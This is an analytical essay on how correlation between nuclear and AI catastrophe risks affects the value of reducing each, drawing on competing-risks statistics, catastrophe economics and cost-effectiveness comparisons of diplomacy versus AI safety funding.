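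Whether easing a severe rivalry raises or lowers total risk depends on how much AI risk rises as a result. If easing it cuts nuclear risk from 8% to 2%, and AI risk starts at 4%, total risk still falls as long as AI risk stays below about 9.9%. Governments could therefore accept more than a doubling of AI risk in return for the lower nuclear risk. They could do better still by easing the rivalry and finding another way to restrain AI. If AI risk stayed at 4%, total risk would be only 5.9%.

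### The same correlation, different gains

The calculations so far assume that ending nuclear risk leaves AI risk unchanged. That may be false, because a nuclear war could prevent an AI catastrophe that would otherwise have happened. A war that killed everyone would certainly prevent one, and a less destructive war might do so by destroying the factories that make advanced chips.

Suppose that of 10,000 possible futures, 500 contain a nuclear catastrophe, 1,000 contain an AI catastrophe, 8,500 contain neither, and none contains both. The total risk is 15%, and the correlation between the two catastrophes is about −0.08.

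One possible explanation is that the 500 wars happen only in worlds where nobody would ever have built dangerous AI. Ending nuclear risk would then save all 500 worlds, a gain of 5 points.

Another explanation is that war happened before an AI catastrophe could. AI catastrophe happens in 1,000 of the 9,500 futures without a war, or 10.5%. If the 500 futures with a war were otherwise similar, about 53 of them would have had an AI catastrophe without the war. Ending nuclear risk would save the other 447 or so, raising the chance of avoiding both catastrophes by about 4.5 percentage points.

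The gain could also be much smaller. Suppose the wars happen mainly in hostile futures, where governments also take great risks with AI. If all 500 of those worlds would have suffered an AI catastrophe after avoiding war, ending nuclear risk would achieve nothing lasting. The record and the correlation are the same in all three cases because they show which catastrophes happened, not what would have happened without the war.

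### Competing risks in medicine

Medical statisticians face the same problem when they ask how much longer people would live if nobody died of cancer. Some people who die of cancer at 70 would otherwise have died of heart disease at 72, and others would have lived to 95, but statisticians can't tell them apart because they only observe the death from cancer.

In *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, Tsiatis (1975) analysed this for a laboratory animal exposed to several possible causes of death. In his model, each cause has a potential survival time, the age at which the animal would die if that were the only danger. The animal dies at the earliest of these ages. Researchers can observe the "crude" probabilities, which describe how often animals survive to each age and then die of a particular cause. They want the "net" probabilities, which describe how long animals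 would live if only one cause existed.

Tsiatis proved that the crude probabilities do not determine the net ones. For any set of crude probabilities, a model with independent causes fits perfectly, but so do infinitely many models with dependent causes. Researchers who assumed independence had often been pleased when their calculations agreed with the data, but by Tsiatis's theorem this agreement is no evidence for independence.

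He illustrated the possible error with two invented diseases. The probability that an animal would escape disease 1 until age *t*<sub>1</sub> and disease 2 until age *t*<sub>2</sub> is

exp(−*λt*<sub>1</sub> − *μt*<sub>2</sub> − *δt*<sub>1</sub>*t*<sub>2</sub>)

Here *λ* and *μ* set how quickly each disease would kill by itself, and *δ* sets how far the diseases depend on each other. When *δ* is positive, animals that could survive one disease for a long time tend to die sooner of the other. With his values of 0.1 for *λ*, 0.2 for *μ* and 0.02 for *δ*, fewer than 1% of animals survive both diseases to age 10 (in arbitrary units). If a cure removed disease 2, 37% would survive to that age, but a researcher who assumed independence would predict only 14%, even with perfect data on every death.

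The direction of this error matches the arithmetic for catastrophes. Because the diseases are negatively correlated, a researcher who assumes they are independent underestimates the benefit of curing one. If they were positively correlated, the researcher would overestimate it.

Better data can sometimes solve the medical problem. *The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) gives conditions under which information about the individuals, such as their age or treatment, allows researchers to recover the net probabilities in two common kinds of model. This requires many individuals who differ in relevant ways. The equivalent for nuclear and AI catastrophe would be data from many worlds with different degrees of rivalry, but researchers can observe only one world.

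Even without such information, the data still set limits. In *The marginal distributions of lifetime variables which right censor each other*, Bedford and Meilijson describe the problem for a machine that can fail in two ways, and credit the statistician Peterson with the tightest limits at any single time. In the record of 10,000 futures, these limits would put AI risk without nuclear war between 10% and 15%. The gain from ending nuclear risk would then be between 0 and 5 percentage points, a range no narrower than the one found from the two separate risks without knowing their overlap.

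Narrowing the range requires understanding how the causes of death work. Tsiatis quotes another statistician's question, whether people with heart disease are more likely than others to die of pneumonia. The corresponding question here is whether a world that narrowly avoided nuclear war would be more likely than others to mishandle AI. Historians and political scientists could study this by looking at how governments handled other dangerous technologies after a crisis.

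The distinction also affects what a forecast means. A forecaster who gives AI a 10% chance of causing extinction this century might mean the chance that AI causes it before anything else does, or the chance that AI would cause it if nothing else did. Asking about AI risk "if there is no nuclear war" doesn't fully remove the ambiguity, because peace is evidence that rivalry is mild. In the running example, AI risk is 9.8% in the futures that happen to avoid a nuclear catastrophe, but 10% if someone removes the nuclear risk from every future.

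### Dividing a budget between independent risks

Elga and colleagues asked how to divide a fixed budget between several independent risks to give humanity the best chance of surviving all of them. Because the risks are independent, that chance is the product of the chances of surviving each one. With risks of 5% and 10%, it is 95% × 90% = 85.5%.

This makes a small improvement against a severe risk surprisingly valuable. In an example from Elga and colleagues, humanity has a 4% chance of surviving one catastrophe and a 40% chance of surviving another, which gives it a 1.6% chance of surviving both. Raising the 4% to 9% is better than raising the 40% to 80%, because it increases the chance of surviving both to 3.6% rather than 3.2%.

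In their model, the chance of surviving risk *i* is *s<sub>i</sub>* + *a<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*, where *s<sub>i</sub>* is the chance without any spending, *v<sub>i</sub>* is the amount spent on that risk, and *a<sub>i</sub>* is how much each unit of money raises the chance. The best plan depends on the ratio *s<sub>i</sub>*/*a<sub>i</sub>*, which they call complacency. It is low when a risk is severe or cheap to reduce. Money should go first to the risk with the lowest complacency, which rises with spending, until it equals the next lowest. The two risks should then receive equal amounts until their complacency reaches that of a third risk or the budget runs out.

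Suppose humanity has a 20% chance of surviving one risk and a 40% chance of surviving another, and spending the whole budget on either would raise that chance by 50 percentage points. The best plan spends 70% of the budget on the more severe risk and 30% on the other. This raises each chance to 55% and gives a 30.3% chance of surviving both. An equal split would give 29.3%, and spending everything on the more severe risk would give 28%.

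This differs from Toby Ord's recommendation in *The Precipice* that the world divide its resources in proportion to each risk's contribution to total risk when the risks are equally tractable, or when nobody knows which is more tractable. *A critique of The Precipice* praises the mathematics he uses to combine risks but objects that he does not justify this rule, which the source he credits states only as a conjecture.

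The two recommendations rest on different assumptions about what extra money achieves. Elga and colleagues assume that each extra dollar spent on a risk reduces it by the same amount, which they acknowledge is unrealistic in most cases. Under that assumption, if risks of 5% and 10% respond equally to spending, a small budget should go entirely to the 10% risk. Ord's rule fits low risks with diminishing returns, for example when each doubling of spending on a risk reduces it by the same fraction. The 10% risk would then get about two-thirds of the money.

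### How people divide the money

In their first experiment, Elga and colleagues asked people in the United States to act as the director of an organisation that reduces existential risk. In each of six problems, participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three risks, aiming to minimise the chance that any of the disasters happened. The analysis included the 783 people who finished and passed an attention check.

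Participants spread the money too evenly. They generally gave more to risks that were cheap to reduce, as they should have, but gave too little weight to how likely humanity was to survive each risk. In a simple formula fitted to the choices, their weight on the chance of survival was 0.97, compared with the 3.63 that best matched the optimal choices. Their weight on how much money would help was much closer, at 2.39 compared with 2.98.

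A second experiment tested whether the wording had caused the poor results. One group of 797 people saw the chance of avoiding each disaster instead of the chance of suffering it. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply that chance, which gave them almost everything they needed to find the best plan. Neither change improved the results. The factors may have confused people, since 59% of participants in that group failed the attention check, compared with about 34% in the other.

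Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers several complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on total risk, instead of asking them to compare projects one at a time. This would also help with projects that address a shared cause, because their effect on total risk isn't the sum of their effects on each risk. But the experiments did not test this format, and the participants were members of the public. Officials who divide budgets might do better, or they might make the same mistakes more confidently.

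### Does this matter when risks are low?

The experiment used much higher risks than most people think we face. When Elga posted a summary online, a commenter pointed out that humanity started the example problem with less than a 0.1% chance of surviving all three disasters. If each risk is 10% or less, the commenter argued, the combined gain from reducing several risks is close to the sum of the separate gains, and a funder can choose whatever lowers a single risk most per dollar.

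Elga agreed that the effect is modest at such levels, and said that Ord makes the same point in Appendix D of *The Precipice*. He calculated that if humanity has a 90% chance of surviving one risk and a 99% chance of surviving another, a small increase in the chance of surviving the more severe risk is worth 10% more than an equal increase for the other. If the lower chance is 80%, it is worth 24% more.

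Ord's estimates, which add up to a total risk of 1 in 6, give corrections of a similar size. If the risks were independent, ending his 0.1% nuclear risk would lower the total by about 0.083 percentage points, and ending his 10% AI risk would lower it by about 9.3 percentage points. The uncertainty in his estimates is far larger than these corrections.

The commenter's argument assumes that the risks are independent. If they are strongly positively correlated, the correction can be large even when both risks are low. If every nuclear catastrophe happened in a future that AI would destroy anyway, ending a 5% nuclear risk would gain nothing. But a shared cause has to be extremely strong to produce that much overlap. Even if severe rivalry accounted for all of the nuclear risk and all of the AI risk in the running example, the overlap would be only 1%, and ending nuclear risk would still gain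 4 of the possible 5 percentage points.

Small risks also build up if they recur. *People Missallocate Risk-Reduction Investments in Decisions Under Extinction Risk* describes an experiment in which participants played 100 rounds with risks of 2.5%, 5% or 10%, and lost their accumulated bonus if they drew the extinction outcome. A player who faced an unreduced 2.5% risk in every round would have an 8% chance of surviving all 100. A funder who adds risks together will get a nearly correct total for a single year, but can greatly overstate the total over many decades.

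## The value of acting when the world could suffer both

A nuclear war that killed 500 million people would leave more than 7 billion alive, and an AI catastrophe could then kill many of the survivors. Total risk leaves out the harm from that second catastrophe, which is right only if the war left nothing more to lose. Ord and Clare both think even a very large war probably would not do that, though they are guessing.

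If people survive the first catastrophe, the second can compound the losses by further damaging an already damaged world. Positive correlation between the two risks can then raise the value of preventing just one catastrophe, whereas it lowers that value when either would be final.

### Why a further loss can hurt more

Martin and Pindyck (2015), in *Averting Catastrophes*, ask which catastrophes a society should pay to avert when it faces several. They assume that most of these catastrophes, including nuclear war, could happen more than once, and that each one permanently cuts consumption (the goods and services people use) by some fraction.

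Losing a given amount of consumption hurts poor people more than rich people. How much more depends on a number that economists call relative risk aversion, *η*. If consumption is *C*, each person's utility in the model is

*C*<sup>1 − *η*</sup> / (1 − *η*)

When *η* is 2, this equals −1/*C*, so harm is the inverse of consumption. Harm is 1 at the normal level of consumption, 2 at half that level and 4 at a quarter. The first halving adds 1 to harm and the second adds 2, even though it removes only half as much consumption.

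A world that has already suffered one catastrophe has less to lose, but each unit it loses matters more. Martin and Pindyck show that the second effect outweighs the first whenever *η* is above 1. They note that estimates of *η* in finance and macroeconomics are usually between 2 and 5.

### The two-period example

Suppose two catastrophes are certain to happen on some future date unless society averts them, and each would halve consumption. Society can avert either by giving up a share of its consumption both today and on that date. Suppose also that *η* is 2 and that harm today counts the same as harm later.

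If society does nothing, harm is 1 today and 4 later, for a total of 5. Averting one catastrophe would reduce the total to 3 if it cost nothing. Giving up 40% of consumption on both dates would raise the total back to 5 (3 ÷ 0.6), so 40% is the most society would pay. Averting both at no cost would reduce the total to 2, so society would pay up to 60%, since 2 ÷ 0.4 is also 5.

| Choice | Harm before paying | Most society would pay | Harm if averting each costs 35% |
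|---|---|---|---|
| Avert neither | 5 | | 5 |
| Avert one | 3 | 40% | 4.62 |
| Avert both | 2 | 60% | 4.73 |

If society faced only one possible catastrophe, it would pay 33% to avert it. A second threat raises this to 40%, because the second catastrophe would leave people poorer and make any further loss more painful.

If averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, society does best by averting exactly one, even though each project looks worthwhile on its own. Once society has averted one, averting the other is worth 33% of the remaining consumption, which is less than it costs.

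Martin and Pindyck extend this to catastrophes that arrive at random and can recur. They find that starting with the most serious catastrophe and then considering the others can give the wrong answer. In one of their examples, averting the worst of three catastrophes is worth 50% of consumption and costs 33%, while averting either of the others is worth 37.5% and costs 20%. If society could avert only one, it should choose the worst. Averting all three would be better than averting only the worst, but the best plan is to avert only the two lesser ones.

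They also tried rough figures for seven dangers, including nuclear terrorism but not nuclear war or AI. Averting each was worth more than it cost, but with *η* at 2 the best plan was to avert all except a climate catastrophe and earthquakes. With *η* at 4, it was to avert all except bioterrorism, storms and earthquakes.

These surprising choices arise when projects' costs or combined benefits are large compared with the whole economy. Suppose averting nuclear catastrophe were worth half of all consumption, and society had already paid to avert it. With *η* at 2, an AI programme that cost 0.1% of consumption would then have to be worth about 0.2%, instead of 0.1%, to justify its cost. Diplomacy and safety research would probably be worth well over that if they worked, so the model gives little reason to neglect either risk.

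The increase from 33% to 40% is more relevant. Someone who expects an AI catastrophe has more reason to prevent nuclear war if they think the catastrophe will leave survivors, because the war would make those survivors poorer. They have less reason to prevent it if they expect AI to kill everyone.

### One policy for two catastrophes

For most of their analysis, Martin and Pindyck assume that averting one catastrophe does nothing to avert the others. They relax this assumption for nuclear and biological terrorism, which the same security measures might prevent. They treat the two as a single catastrophe that occurs as often as both combined and does either nuclear or biological damage each time.

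A policy that averts both catastrophes can be worth a great deal. If it cost 35% of consumption in the two-period example, harm would be 2 ÷ 0.65 = 3.08, compared with 4.62 if the same spending averted only one. The joint policy would still be the better choice at any cost below about 57% of consumption.

Their method also works for a policy that reduces each risk without eliminating it. In the running example, it would combine the 3 points of nuclear risk and 6 points of AI risk that disappear when severe rivalry ends, and leave the remaining 2 points of nuclear risk and 4 points of AI risk as separate dangers.

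But the same policy can prevent two catastrophes that aren't correlated. In the model, a nuclear attack is no more likely in a future that also contains a biological one. Severe rivalry does make the two catastrophes more likely to occur in the same future, so the effect of that correlation has to be calculated separately.

### What correlation does

Suppose two catastrophes each have a 10% chance of happening, each would halve consumption, and harm is again the inverse of consumption. If they are independent, there is an 81% chance of neither, an 18% chance of exactly one and a 1% chance of both. Expected harm is 0.81 × 1 + 0.18 × 2 + 0.01 × 4 = 1.21. The table compares this with two extremes, and with the results if either catastrophe would be final.

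| | Independent | Always coincide | Never coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compounding loss: expected harm | 1.21 | 1.30 | 1.20 |
| Gain from averting one | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Gain from averting both | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Final loss: total risk | 19% | 10% | 20% |
| Gain from averting one | 9 points | 0 points | 10 points |
| Gain from averting both | 19 points | 10 points | 20 points |

When losses compound, averting one catastrophe is worth most if the two always coincide, because it spares people the fall from half of normal consumption to a quarter, which is more painful than the fall from normal to half. When either loss would be final, averting only one of two catastrophes that always coincide achieves nothing, because the other still happens.

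The reversal depends on how bad both catastrophes together are, compared with one. Let *k* be the harm from both divided by the harm from either alone, assuming they are equally bad. Measured in units of one catastrophe's harm,

expected harm = nuclear risk + AI risk + (*k* − 2) × overlap

If either loss would be final, *k* is 1 and the formula gives total risk. If each catastrophe halves consumption, *k* is 1 + 2<sup>*η* − 1</sup>, which is 3 when *η* is 2 and 9 when *η* is 4.

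Correlation makes no difference when *k* is 2, which happens when *η* is 1. Utility is then the logarithm of consumption, so each halving of consumption does the same harm however poor people already are. Martin and Pindyck found that the usual rule for choosing projects also works in this case, so society should avert any catastrophe if doing so is worth more than it costs.

Compounding alone therefore does not produce the reversal. If harm were the amount of consumption lost, the first halving would remove 50% of the original level and the second only 25%. *k* would then be 1.5, and positive correlation would still reduce the value of separate action.

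The next table applies the formula to the running example, with one catastrophe counted as 100 units of harm. The compounding columns show the results if each catastrophe halves consumption.

| Action | Either loss is final | Compounding, *η* = 1 | Compounding, *η* = 2 | Compounding, *η* = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End all nuclear risk | 4.3 | 5.0 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| End all AI risk | 9.3 | 10.0 | 10.7 | 14.8 |
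| End severe rivalry | 8.4 | 9.0 | 9.6 | 13.2 |

Most of the difference between the columns would remain if the two risks were independent. With *η* at 2, the correlation raises the value of ending nuclear risk from 5.5 units to 5.7. With *η* at 4, it raises that value from 8.5 to 9.8, because the harm from both catastrophes together is much greater.

Adding up the gains from separate programmes against rivalry's effect on each risk overstates their joint value here, whereas under final loss it understated that value. With *η* at 2, the two programmes are worth 3.5 and 6.5 units on their own, or about 10 in total, but only 9.6 together. The total is too high because it counts the prevention of some double catastrophes twice.

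### Lives as well as livelihoods

The worst effect of a nuclear war would be the deaths, so a drop in consumption is an odd way to describe one. Martin and Pindyck (2019), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, added a type of catastrophe that kills part of the population and leaves the survivors' consumption unchanged. Their example is a severe pandemic.

To compare deaths with lost consumption, they use the value of a statistical life, which is estimated from what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of dying. They set it at 7 times a person's lifetime consumption, and most estimates are between 3 and 10 times. With *η* at 2, one death is then as bad as an 88% drop in a living person's consumption. By their formula, the deaths of a tenth of the population, about 800 million people, are as bad as a 41% drop in everyone's consumption. That is nearly as bad as the halving in the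 examples above, even if the survivors are no poorer.

They found that the risk of one kind of catastrophe can make averting another much more valuable. With *η* at 3 and cautious assumptions about pandemics, society would give up about 10% of its consumption to avert them. Around two-fifths of that 10% is due to the danger of severe economic contractions.

Part of this result comes from putting a money value on lives. In the model, a life is worth a fixed multiple of consumption, but each unit of consumption matters more in a poorer world. With *η* at 2, a death therefore does twice as much harm after consumption has halved. Martin and Pindyck acknowledge that tying the value of a life to wealth would be a problem when comparing rich and poor people, and they avoid it by assuming everyone is equally well off before a catastrophe. But the same problem arises when comparing a death before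 a nuclear war with one after it.

Counting every life equally gives a different answer. If two catastrophes each kill a tenth of the people alive at the time, the first kills 800 million out of 8 billion and the second kills 720 million. That makes *k* 1.9, and positive correlation slightly reduces the value of preventing one catastrophe. If each killed half the population, *k* would be 1.5. The case for the reversal therefore depends on what happens to the survivors, who may face hunger, disease and the loss of institutions that took centuries to build.

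Which catastrophes society should avert can also depend on the value of a life. Martin and Pindyck (2017), in *Death and Destruction in the Economics of Catastrophes*, compared a deadly virus with nuclear terrorism, which they treated as mainly an economic disaster. Averting either cost 5% of consumption. With *η* at 4, society should avert both if a life is worth 7 times lifetime consumption, but only nuclear terrorism if it is worth 3 times. The simple formula they had used to choose among catastrophes also no longer works once deaths are included, so they had to calculate welfare separately for each combination.

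Estimates of the value of a life that are based on small risks may not apply to enormous ones. If each life is valued at 7 times lifetime consumption, the lives of everyone in the United States are worth about $3,000 trillion, roughly four times the present value of the country's economic output over the next 40 years. In a revised draft of *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2020) defend this measure by arguing that even a severe pandemic gives each person only a small chance of dying. That defence is much weaker for someone in a city that a nuclear missile might hit.

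### Which kind of loss fits which future

Suppose a nuclear war kills hundreds of millions of people, and decades later an AI system kills everyone who is left. For illustration, suppose extinction counts as 100 units of harm and a nuclear war as 10. If extinction wipes out whatever the war left, the total harm from both is still about 100.

With the probabilities in the running example, ending nuclear risk is then worth 0.43 units, 14% less than the 0.50 if nothing else threatened the world. Ending AI risk is worth 9.93 instead of 10, a reduction of less than 1%. Positive correlation noticeably lowers the value of nuclear work but hardly affects the value of AI work. This calculation slightly undervalues preventing the war, because it leaves out the decades of peace people would have had before the AI catastrophe.

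Compounding loss is a better description if the AI catastrophe is survivable, such as a pandemic from a pathogen designed with AI. A nuclear war would leave fewer hospitals and laboratories to fight it. The examples above may understate the harm, because they assume that each catastrophe takes the same share of what remains. If the pandemic took three-quarters of a weakened world's consumption instead of half, harm with *η* at 2 would rise to 8 instead of 4.

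The time between the catastrophes also matters. If the world had fully recovered from the war before the pandemic, the pandemic would do no more harm than if the war had never happened. The total loss would be the sum of the two, and correlation would make little difference. The evidence on recovery comes from much smaller shocks. Martin and Pindyck cite research on economic disasters finding that countries regain about half of the lost output on average. Recovery from a nuclear war that destroyed cities and farmland could be much slower.

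Two catastrophes in quick succession might also permanently collapse a civilisation that could have survived either one alone. Suppose, again with invented figures, that either catastrophe alone has a 1% chance of causing permanent collapse, while both together have a 20% chance. In the running example, fewer than 5% of the futures with any catastrophe contain both, but those futures would account for half of the risk of permanent collapse. Preventing either catastrophe would be especially valuable in the futures where both would otherwise happen. Nobody knows whether the real chance of collapse rises this steeply when both occur.

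If the AI catastrophe comes first, the value of preventing nuclear war depends on what remains. An engineered pandemic could leave frightened governments with their nuclear arsenals intact, and a war would then add to the losses. A permanent AI takeover might end humanity's long-term potential, but a nuclear war could still kill the people living under it.

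## Choosing between the shared cause and separate action

A foundation choosing between easing the rivalry between two governments and making AI safer has to compare the cost of each as well as how much total risk each would remove, because easing the rivalry may cost far more.

### Break-even costs

In the running example, cutting the chance of severe rivalry by a tenth, from 50% to 45%, lowers total risk by 0.84 percentage points. Cutting AI risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.93 points, and cutting nuclear risk by a tenth lowers it by 0.43 points. Work on rivalry is a better use of money than work on AI risk if

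0.84 ÷ (cost of a tenth off rivalry) > 0.93 ÷ (cost of a tenth off AI risk)

Reducing rivalry by a tenth is therefore more cost-effective than reducing AI risk by a tenth only if it costs less than 0.9 times as much. For the same reduction in nuclear risk, the threshold is 1.9 times.

Rivalry affects both risks, but reducing it by a tenth achieves less than reducing AI risk by a tenth, because some of each risk remains even when rivalry is mild. Reducing rivalry by a tenth lowers nuclear risk from 5% to 4.7% and AI risk from 10% to 9.4%, a relative reduction of only 6% in each.

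The next table shows how the break-even ratios change if rivalry matters less. The bottom row uses Ord's estimate for great-power war, "something like a tenth", as the figure for rivalry.

| Effect of severe rivalry | Gain from a tenth off rivalry | Gain from a tenth off AI risk | Gain from a tenth off nuclear risk | Break-even against AI work | Break-even against nuclear work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
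| Quadruples both risks | 0.84 points | 0.93 points | 0.43 points | 0.9 | 1.9 |
| Raises AI risk only from 8% to 12% | 0.46 points | 0.94 points | 0.44 points | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Accounts for a tenth of each risk | 0.14 points | 0.95 points | 0.45 points | 0.15 | 0.3 |

These ratios apply if either catastrophe would be final. If losses compound instead, with *η* at 4, the ratio against AI work stays at 0.9 and the ratio against nuclear work falls from 1.9 to 1.4. The choice therefore depends more on how strongly rivalry drives AI risk than on how the losses combine.

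### How hard is rivalry to reduce?

Clare guesses in the 80,000 Hours guide that reducing the chance of conflict by a given amount is at least 10 times harder than reducing a specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe, by the same amount. If this applied to rivalry in the running example, the cost of rivalry work would have to fall by a factor of about eleven to compete with AI work, and by a factor of five to compete with nuclear work.

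Clare's own conclusion is milder. He counts five dangers that lower tension would reduce: conventional war, nuclear war, biological weapons, AI and future technologies. If reducing tension is ten times as hard as working on one danger directly, but helps with five, it does about half as much good for the same effort. He therefore advises people to work on conflict only if they would be at least two or three times more effective there. He calls the calculation very rough, and it treats the five dangers as equally large.

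This is difficult partly because experts disagree about what would help. Clare notes that scholars of international relations still argue about when deterrence works and whether trade makes countries more peaceful. If a policy has a 60% chance of easing the rivalry and a 40% chance of worsening it by the same amount, its expected benefit is a fifth of what it would be if the policy were certain to help, so getting the same expected benefit takes five times the resources.

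Nuclear policy has the same problem. In *Global Catastrophic Nuclear Risk*, a guide for donors, Ruhl (2023) writes that "we do not really know" how to reduce the risk of an all-out war between the United States and Russia. Experts even disagree about whether a promise never to use nuclear weapons first would be desirable.

According to *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the research group CEARCH calculated that each dollar spent lobbying for limits on arsenals removes about 9 ten-billionths of nuclear risk. At that rate, cutting nuclear risk by a tenth would cost about $110 million. The post's guess is that the true effect is a hundredth as large, which raises the cost to $11 billion. Rivalry work would then break even at about $220 million using CEARCH's estimate, or $22 billion using the post's. CEARCH warned that its estimates usually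 fall after deeper research, partly because the options that look best are often the ones whose benefits researchers have overestimated.

### Unofficial talks and hotlines

Unofficial diplomacy, in which scientists, former officials and other people outside government meet their counterparts from a rival country, is probably the cheapest way for a foundation to work on rivalry. Founders Pledge's *Theories of Change for Track II Diplomacy* estimates that a session usually costs $100,000 to $300,000. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, has supported American–Chinese talks, with $100,000 for talks on AI and $200,000 for talks on nuclear risks.

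At these prices, the talks would need only a tiny effect to match AI work. Suppose cutting AI risk by a tenth costs $1 billion. Ten sessions costing $2 million in total would match AI work if they lowered the chance of severe rivalry from 50% to about 49.99%. No study could detect an effect that small, so neither supporters nor critics of the talks can prove whether they work.

The best-known example is Pugwash, a series of conferences that brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War. Participants proposed sealed earthquake detectors to check for secret nuclear tests, which would have meant the Soviet Union did not have to admit foreign inspectors. President Kennedy's science adviser and the head of the US Atomic Energy Commission credited Pugwash with a breakthrough. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 did not use the detectors, but Founders Pledge finds strong evidence that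 the idea helped revive the negotiations. Founders Pledge is more doubtful about other successes that the organisers claim, because the organisers have an interest in promoting their own work.

Statistics add little evidence on whether unofficial talks work. A study by Tobias Böhmelt, cited by Founders Pledge, suggests that official mediation is 1.2 times as effective when unofficial talks accompany it. But governments may allow unofficial talks mainly in disputes that are already easier to settle. A comment on *The Pugwash Conferences and the Anti-Ballistic Missile*, a case study of such talks, adds that there are few cases and no randomised trials, and that the same conditions can both make talks possible and produce a good outcome.

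Hotlines are just as hard to evaluate. During the 1967 Middle East war, President Johnson used the hotline to Moscow to explain why American aircraft were flying towards a damaged American ship. The message may have prevented a misunderstanding, but nobody knows whether the Soviet Union would otherwise have reacted dangerously. Hotlines also work only if the other side answers, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

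### Where the people and money already are

A field that already has many people and a lot of money offers fewer easy improvements. Clare estimates that about 13,000 people work on the aspects of great-power conflict that his guide covers. He starts with 250,000 US government employees in related work and 10,000 people in think tanks and universities, and assumes 5% of their effort is relevant. Including other countries could double or triple the total. An older 80,000 Hours estimate was that about 400 people worked on existential risk from AI.

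Suppose each doubling of the workforce removed the same share of either problem. One more person working on AI risk would then remove about 30 times as large a share of it as one more person working on rivalry would remove of rivalry. If the AI risk workforce had since grown to 4,000 people, the difference would be only about threefold.

The count of 13,000 may also overstate how many people work on easing rivalry, because many of these officials are trying to win the competition. Founders Pledge's *Great power conflict report* describes unofficial diplomacy as highly neglected. It also finds that most of the long-term danger from great-power conflict comes from failures of cooperation and from new technologies such as AI, while nuclear issues attract more philanthropic money. It therefore recommends diplomacy about emerging technology, but warns that projects in this area can cause large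 harms as well as large benefits.

*Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* puts spending on nuclear risk at about $4 billion in 2020 and spending on AI safety at $114 million in 2023, a 35-fold difference. The nuclear figure is the average of a range from $1 billion to $10 billion, and both figures are now several years old.

Most of the nuclear money comes from governments. Ruhl describes a large shortfall in private funding, which makes some nuclear projects less crowded than one would expect from the total. Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which also covers AI and biological risks, granted only $1.67 million in 2025, according to its *GCR Fund Impact Report* (2025).

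Large government budgets can also help a small funder. Ruhl gives the example of Cooperative Threat Reduction, the American programme that secured and dismantled Soviet weapons. Philanthropists drew attention to the problem early, and the government then paid for most of the work. But attention is also scarce. Brookings (2025) argues that the American focus on great-power conflict obscures other threats, especially AI, though it accepts that some of this focus is unavoidable.

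### Shulman's case for AI work

In early 2024, Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, wrote in comments on *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated* that he had favoured giving nuclear work unrelated to AI less than 1% as much extra money as AI work. He thinks AI poses larger and more likely dangers in the near future, that people can do more about them, and that fewer people are working on them. Recent progress in AI had lowered the nuclear share further.

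Shulman also thinks a nuclear war with present arsenals would be very unlikely to directly cause human extinction, and he considers Ord's estimate too high. He would judge measures against famine in neutral countries mainly by the lives they save now, as a funder would judge a health charity. To benefit future generations, he favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, biological risks.

The post itself goes much further, putting the yearly chance of extinction at about 6 in a trillion from nuclear war and 1 in 100,000 from AI. Per dollar already spent on each, it finds AI risk about 60 million times as large. One commenter called the nuclear figure extremely overconfident. If there is even a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001%, the average has to be at least 0.0001%.

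Most of the 60-million-fold gap comes from counting only extinction. With the running example's figures, cutting AI risk by a tenth does about twice as much good as cutting nuclear risk by a tenth. If each doubling of spending on either risk reduced it by the same share, an extra dollar spent on AI risk would do about 76 times as much good as one spent on nuclear risk. A tenfold rise in AI spending would reduce that advantage to about eightfold.

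Shulman himself made the best case for the other side, objecting that the post ignores what a nuclear war would do to civilisation beyond deaths and local destruction. A war that ruined the NATO economies and their chip supply could leave China to build the most powerful AI and make one dictator's rule permanent. It could also release hidden stocks of biological weapons while weakening defences against them. A very effective way to prevent nuclear war could therefore greatly benefit future generations, though he thinks such opportunities are extremely rare.

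The post's author replied that a funder who cares about these indirect dangers should usually work on them directly, and that nobody has shown how likely permanent dictatorship is. This is a good objection to funding nuclear shelters to prevent dictatorship. It is a weaker objection to work that prevents nuclear war, because that also saves hundreds of millions of lives.

Nuclear risk could also grow. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, pointed out that the world had over 70,000 nuclear weapons at the height of the Cold War, compared with 14,000 when he wrote, and that richer countries could now afford far more. At his upper figure of $100 million per long-range missile, a tenth of the $700 billion US military budget would buy 700 a year. Someone who expects a new arms race therefore has more reason to fund work on the rivalry that would cause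 it.

### Measures that work despite rivalry

Safety standards for AI developers and repairs to nuclear warning systems each address one risk without changing the rivalry itself. They can still prevent much of the harm that rivalry causes. In the running example, removing only rivalry's effect on AI risk achieves about two-thirds of the benefit of ending severe rivalry, and removing only its effect on nuclear risk achieves about 30%.

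These measures have to work when relations are bad. Halving AI risk only in futures with severe rivalry would lower total risk by 3.7 points, compared with 1 point for halving it only in futures with mild rivalry. A government can replace a faulty chip in its own warning system without asking its rival, but it may be less willing to enforce a costly AI safety standard if it thinks its rival is catching up.

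Some separate measures, such as common AI standards, would also take less effort if relations were better. The break-even ratios leave out this benefit, so they somewhat undervalue work to reduce rivalry.

### Work that may arrive too late

Supporters credit Pugwash with the test ban treaty and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which came six and fifteen years after its first meeting in 1957. Work to reduce rivalry that took that long would come too late to prevent an AI catastrophe in the next few years.

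Suppose diplomacy takes ten years to have any effect, three-quarters of this century's AI risk falls within those ten years, and nuclear risk is spread evenly over the century. Reducing rivalry by a tenth would then lower total risk by only about 0.4 points, and the break-even ratio against AI work that starts helping immediately would fall from 0.9 to about 0.4. If safety research also took years to produce results, diplomacy would lose less of its relative value.

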